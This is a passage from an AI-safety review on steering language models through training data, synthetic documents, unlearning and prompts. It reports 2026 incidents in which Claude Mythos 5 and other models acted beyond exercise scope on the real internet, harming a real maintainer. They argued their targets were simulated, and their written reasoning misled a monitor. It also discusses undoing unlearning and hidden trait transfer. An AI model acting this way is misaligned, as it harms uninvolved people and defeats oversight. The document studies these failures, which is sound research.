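Hubinger and colleagues consider this plausible but uncertain. They mainly worry that training might keep the part of the model that pursues goals and discard much of the rest, leaving an agent that seeks rewards. Even if the model remains a predictor, developers may not know which assumption its predictions rest on. "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" could lead to the same rewarded answers. The proof also depends on the penalty, which some researchers leave out. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026), for example, sets it to zero for simplicity.

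Recent experiments partly support the comparison with Bayes' rule. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing an exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation 3.5 percent of the time before training and 99.9 percent afterwards. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 attempts before training, and never did afterwards.

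Clay and colleagues also trained a model on one competition mathematics problem, which it initially solved 3.9 percent of the time. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 10.2 percent, while giving credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2 percent. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour. But the model could already solve the problem occasionally, so the training could also have just made correct answers more frequent. When they trained the model beforehand to avoid the correct answer completely, credit for intermediate steps did not bring the answer back, though the model relearned some of the steps.

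Another of their results is harder to explain as an update. Random rewards carry no information about which answer is better, so in the ideal case they should leave the model unchanged. But when Clay and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 3, an open language model, on 100 math prompts with random rewards, its accuracy on school math problems fell from 86 to about 32 percent. Real training can evidently change a model in ways the formula does not predict.

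Marks and colleagues tested more directly whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still a neutral predictor. They wrote a message from a user who would flip a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant calculating the odds of a dice roll, which Claude likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time.

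Across 50 versions of this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to favour the coin result that led to the task it preferred. Its pre-trained model typically gave each result a probability of about 50 percent. This is good evidence against the view that post-training only selects which character a predictor predicts, because the coin was not part of anything the assistant said. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations. The whole network may have acquired the assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to predict stories that go the way the assistant would like. The assistant's traits may also have affected the network's predictions of other people.

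Other evidence suggests that post-training leaves much of the predictor intact. As in the cat poem example, a post-trained model may still continue text like a pre-trained one when the chat formatting is missing. Marks and colleagues also report that autoencoder features usually carry over from the pre-trained model. In one study they cite, fewer than 1 percent of features were specific to the post-trained model. They conclude that the view of fine-tuning as pure conditioning is "somewhat too strong", but still find it useful to think of an assistant as a character the network has learned to simulate.

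It is unclear how long this will remain useful. Marks and colleagues saw no sign that it became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they expect that much more post-training could produce goals that don't belong to any character. Hubinger thinks small amounts of reinforcement learning mostly draw out a character the model could already simulate, but that training on long tasks, such as running a business for profit, could create an agent that plans ahead and seeks resources. In November 2025, he wrote that developers were not yet doing much of this training but were clearly moving towards it.

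One reader of that essay objected that the distinction offers little protection, because users will ask a predictor what an intelligent agent would do to reach a goal, and a good prediction will include seeking power. In reply to another reader, Hubinger makes the related point that as models become more capable, training favours characters that fit those capabilities, and a capable hostile character is more dangerous than the crude ones seen so far. This is the earlier problem with improbable observations, except that the observation comes from the reward instead of being written by a person.

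If a model's preferences can shift its prediction of a coin flip, as the coin test suggests, they could also shift its estimate of the chance of a theft, and the calculations with the camera and the scale would start from the wrong numbers. The vault's owner could use the pre-trained version for forecasts instead, since it gave roughly even odds on the coin, but pre-trained models can be awkward to work with. When Hubinger and colleagues had OpenAI's early model davinci always choose the most probable next token, it tended to repeat itself or recite text it had memorised.

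## How well control of data and inputs works in practice

Conditioning a predictor on observations works only if people can control what the model observes. Developers try to do this by leaving text out of the training data, adding text they have written, retraining finished models to forget things, and describing a model's situation in its prompt. This looks easier than interpreting activations, because people can read text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls "just get better data" an extremely strong baseline for any method that uses a model's internals to influence training. But a model can still draw conclusions from the chosen text that developers did not intend.

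### Leaving text out

Some of the best evidence that filtering works comes from biology. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Before training some of the models, the researchers removed documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their filter searched for technical terms and passed suspicious documents to a classifier. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology and did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

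The group then tried to teach the filtered models what the filtering had left out. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than safeguards added after training could withstand. This resistance may not extend to every kind of model. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found filtering effective for protein models whose weights anyone can download, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

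False alarms are less of a problem for a filter than for a monitor. Suppose that 10,000 of 100 million documents are dangerous, and that a filter catches 99 percent of these and wrongly removes 5 percent of the rest. It removes about 5 million harmless documents, but nobody has to investigate them, and losing them may barely affect the model. The 100 dangerous documents that remain are a bigger concern, especially if one is enough for the model to learn from.

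Filtering training data also blocks only one way for a model to get dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had retrieved it.

Other developers filter training data by date, which Hubinger and colleagues suggested as a way to keep a model from learning about powerful AI systems. In 2025, Daniel Göttlich and colleagues described a family of models trained only on text from before a cutoff, the earliest in 1913 and the latest in 1946. Each has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, nearly 200 times as many, so a strict date limit makes a model much less capable.

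Dates can also be wrong. A scan of a novel from 1910 may include a preface from 1960. Modern knowledge could also get back in if developers use a modern model to write example conversations for training a historical one to chat.

### What a model can work out for itself

A model can still infer a fact after every statement of it has been removed from the training data. Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues showed this in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They trained the models on distances between known cities and a place identified only by a code number. Afterwards, the models could say that the place was Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. Distances to three cities are generally enough to locate a point on a globe, but the models had to combine distances from separate training examples.

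These inferences were unreliable, especially from the weaker model and about complicated facts. The biology results also suggest that models with 6.9 billion parameters could not reconstruct much of what the filter had removed. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now old, so a filter that works on a small model may work less well on a large one.

Later experiments are more troubling because nobody designed the data as a puzzle with one answer. In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to give old-fashioned names for birds. It began to behave in other ways as if it were in the nineteenth century, for instance naming the telegraph as a recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identified him, but the model took on his identity and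 became broadly malicious. A filter that examines one document at a time would have no basis for removing any of them.

### Traits that pass through numbers

A careful reader of the whole dataset might notice the pattern in those cases, but Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found in 2025 that training data can also pass on traits that such a reader would miss. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent afterwards. Malicious tendencies could spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

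A tiny model shows how this can happen. Suppose it has two weights, both 0 at first, and represents each prompt as a pair of numbers. It answers by multiplying each number by the corresponding weight and adding the results. Questions about owls are (1, 0), and requests for number lists are (1, 1). Training one copy, the teacher, to like owls changes its weights to (1, 0), so it now answers 1 to both kinds of prompt.

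A second copy, the student, starts at (0, 0) and learns to imitate the teacher's number lists. Its error is 1. Training multiplies the error by (1, 1) and by a step size of 0.5, which moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5). The student now answers number requests exactly as the teacher does. It also answers 0.5 to questions about owls, which it was not trained on, because those questions share a weight with the number requests and training changed that weight.

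Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if a student and a teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher. The effect mostly disappeared when the student and teacher came from different base models, presumably because a different model doesn't use the same weights for owls and numbers. Developers could therefore reduce the risk by recording which model wrote each piece of training data. Inspecting the data would not be enough, since other language models also failed to detect the trait in it.

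### Putting a belief in

Developers can also train a model on documents written to treat a chosen statement as true, which is called synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers used it in the auditing experiment to teach a model the invented facts about reward models. It's an obvious way to give a predictor an assumption that a prompt can't convey.

The difficulty is to tell whether the model has adopted the assumption or only learned to repeat it. Stewart Slocum, Julian Minder and colleagues (2025) measured this in three ways. Suppose the owner of the vault wants a model to believe that there is a second camera behind the pedestal:

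- Generality: when someone asks how long a thief would need, the model should allow for the second camera, although the question doesn't mention it.
- Robustness: the model should keep the belief when someone argues against it or tells the model to look for planted falsehoods.
- Representation: a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones should class the planted statement with the true ones.

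Stating a falsehood in the prompt did badly on these measures, as did directly editing a few of the model's weights. Synthetic documents often produced something close to the model's ordinary knowledge, but they worked less well for statements that contradict basic facts about the world. A model might repeat such a statement but give it up under pressure, and the probes could distinguish it from what the model had learned normally.

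This is a problem for the uses that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. The assumption that no other AI systems exist may be one of the hardest to plant because it conflicts with millions of documents in the training data, while an extra camera in one building conflicts with almost nothing else there.

The earlier doubts about probes for truth apply only to the third measure, but a model could pass the first two by deliberately acting as expected.

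### Taking knowledge out again

If a developer discovers dangerous knowledge after training, starting again with filtered data is usually too expensive. Unlearning is meant to be a cheaper substitute. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) defines the goal as a model indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted data:

Unlearn(θ, D_f) ≈ A(D \ D_f)

Here θ is the set of weights, D is the training data, D_f is the part to forget, and A is the training procedure. Practical methods approximate this by minimising a sum of two losses:

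L = L_forget(θ; D_f) + λ · L_retain(θ; D \ D_f)

L_forget is low when the model does badly on the unwanted material, L_retain is low when it still does well on everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures what the model has stored, so minimising this loss can produce a model that no longer gives the answer but still stores it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes true deletion from suppression of behaviour and names verification as a key challenge.

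In the vault's predictor, for example, setting the multiplier for the "lens is blocked" entry to zero would stop the next step from using that information. Any later training that changed the multiplier would make the information available again, because the earlier layers still compute it.

Something like this seems to happen in real models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data restored knowledge that unlearning methods had supposedly removed. One such method, RMU, pushes a model's activations on dangerous text towards a random direction. In 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues trained RMU models on as few as ten unrelated examples, or removed particular directions from their activations, and recovered most of what RMU had suppressed.

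Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) designed a test in which retraining can't simply teach the model the tested facts again. They used sets of facts in which knowing some doesn't help with the others. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. If accuracy on the rest recovers, those facts must still have been stored in the model after unlearning. The models regained 88 percent of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

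These results are two years old and don't cover every method. Dingeto's probe, for example, no longer recovered hidden answers after unlearning. But a probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence of removal than retraining that recovers nothing, because the information may survive in a form the probe cannot read. Either test requires access to the model's weights or activations, so someone who can only question the model can't tell whether its knowledge is gone.

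*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* proposes moving dangerous knowledge into a few of a model's subnetworks, which developers could then delete. Inspecting the model's structure would confirm that those weights were gone, but not that they had contained every copy of the knowledge.

### Telling a model that its world is simulated

People seem to have more control over the prompt than over any other channel, since they write every word of it. In 2026, several security tests showed that this control can fail badly when the prompt's description doesn't match the other channels.

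In July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during exercises. The task was to retrieve secret data from a fictional organisation's machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to interact with.

Anthropic had trouble establishing afterwards which channels had been open. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access, including one from January that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

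The UK AI Security Institute's tests were different, because it had connected the models to the internet on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the written instructions for some exercises were also faulty, because they prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution.

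### The same evidence, in context and alone

In Anthropic's most serious incident, Mythos 5 at first correctly regarded the exercise as simulated, but it still did so once it had reached the real internet. After finding many genuine domains, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment."

To find out whether the evidence was too weak, Anthropic showed each output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the preceding events, and asked whether it came from a real system. It did the same for an internal research model that had spent a long time testing whether its internet was real:

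| Model | Evidence it called real during the run | Evidence a fresh copy called real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model | 31% | 66% |

The figures for the research model cover only the period in which it was debating the question, so the two rows aren't fully comparable.

Some difference between the columns is reasonable, because a model that has been told it is in a simulation should need more evidence than one that hasn't to conclude that it is on the real internet. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each clue is independent and twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven clues then multiply the odds of reality by 2⁷ = 128, which makes the real internet more likely. Mythos 5 received far more than seven clues, but in its written reasoning it labelled only three as signs of the real internet.

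The calculation fails if the model assumes the simulation is perfect, because every clue is then equally likely whether the setting is real or simulated. The research model reasoned roughly this way and decided it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. Hubinger and colleagues had worried about predictors that believe their data comes from a simulation, a danger that seemed remote in 2023. The research model's simulation was an exercise rather than a hostile trick, but it had a similar effect on the evidence. The model later recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

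*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's report on its own incident, describes the same tendency. Mythos 5 had targeted a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. Asked later whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the presence of an instruction file for AI coding assistants showed that the maintainer was simulated. A real programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it is not evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue.

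### What internal readings added

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to act as it did because it believed its targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Direct questions hadn't settled the matter. Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to a harmful plan, up to 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. That figure fell to about 15 percent well before the model carried out the plan. It also depended on who would supposedly see the answer, rising from 13 to 27 percent when the model was told that its reply was a private note.

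Anthropic tried two tools that read activations. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, it detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text. Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. For 44 of the 234 actions (19 percent) where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, they produced a description indicating that something was real, even though the model's nearby text didn't suggest this.

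These readings could mean that the model had doubts it didn't express. But when one description stated that a real payment page had loaded, the verbalizer might just have been describing a page that looked like any other payment page, rather than a judgment the model had made about its situation. As discussed earlier, it is difficult to tell whether a reading reflects a topic the model is processing or something it believes.

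Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated, the readings repeatedly referred to something like "building a justification for continuing". The company points out that the model was writing a justification then, so the readings may only summarise the text. It calls them weak and inconclusive on their own. For the research model, the readings gave no sign that it held an unspoken belief, while reasoning, that its environment was real.

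Anthropic used the best available tools, which it had built itself, on its own model and could not establish what the model took to be real. The tools did give Anthropic a reason to distrust the model's written reasoning. A monitor that read only this reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

### Replays with the truth stated

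To test whether the false description caused the behaviour, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from two points in the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. In replays from just before the model committed to the harmful plan, these signs raised the share in which it noted that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent, which suggests that the false description was not the cause.

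A blunt statement in the preceding output that the host was on the public internet, not a replica, worked much better. The model never continued along its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminding the model which systems were in scope stopped it 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since. People may therefore control what enters a prompt without controlling how long it affects the model's behavior.

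The research model's behaviour also depended on explicit statements. After it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. Inserting a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real raised this to 100 percent, and inserting one that the internet was simulated lowered it to zero. Claude Opus 4.7 instead assumed that it was allowed to proceed, even though it correctly recognised that its target was a real company. It did so much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised this.

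Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. After about four, the model usually said, when asked, that going ahead would be out of scope and harm a real person. With all 16, it still went ahead in every replay they observed. When they added a section telling it not to, it went ahead in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 31 percent.

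Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently went ahead with actions that they said, when questioned separately, would cause real harm. A model may not believe while working what it says when questioned, or it may believe it in both cases and carry on regardless. These explanations call for different remedies, and the replays alone don't show which is correct. A reliable reading of the model's state during the task would help, but existing readings are weakest there.

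The statements added to the replays were true of the original incident but false of the experiment, in which another program invented every response, so a model that ignored them and concluded it was in a simulation would have been right. This can't easily explain the cases where a model said that it would harm a real person, but it limits what researchers can learn by adding such statements to a test.

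The problem may grow as models get better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 further simulated exercises in which models could go beyond the permitted targets. Mythos 5 reached the most serious stage in 60 percent of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic credits better training for at least part of such improvements, while the institute can't rule out that newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and still reached the most serious stage in 32 percent. The institute left Astra out of its replays of the original incident because the model was too likely to recognise them as simulations.

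Physical separation doesn't depend on what a model believes. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended, and the institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. This is good evidence that controlling channels works when people can close them. Such control helps less with an agent that needs the internet for its work, or with a vault predictor that has to see the footage.
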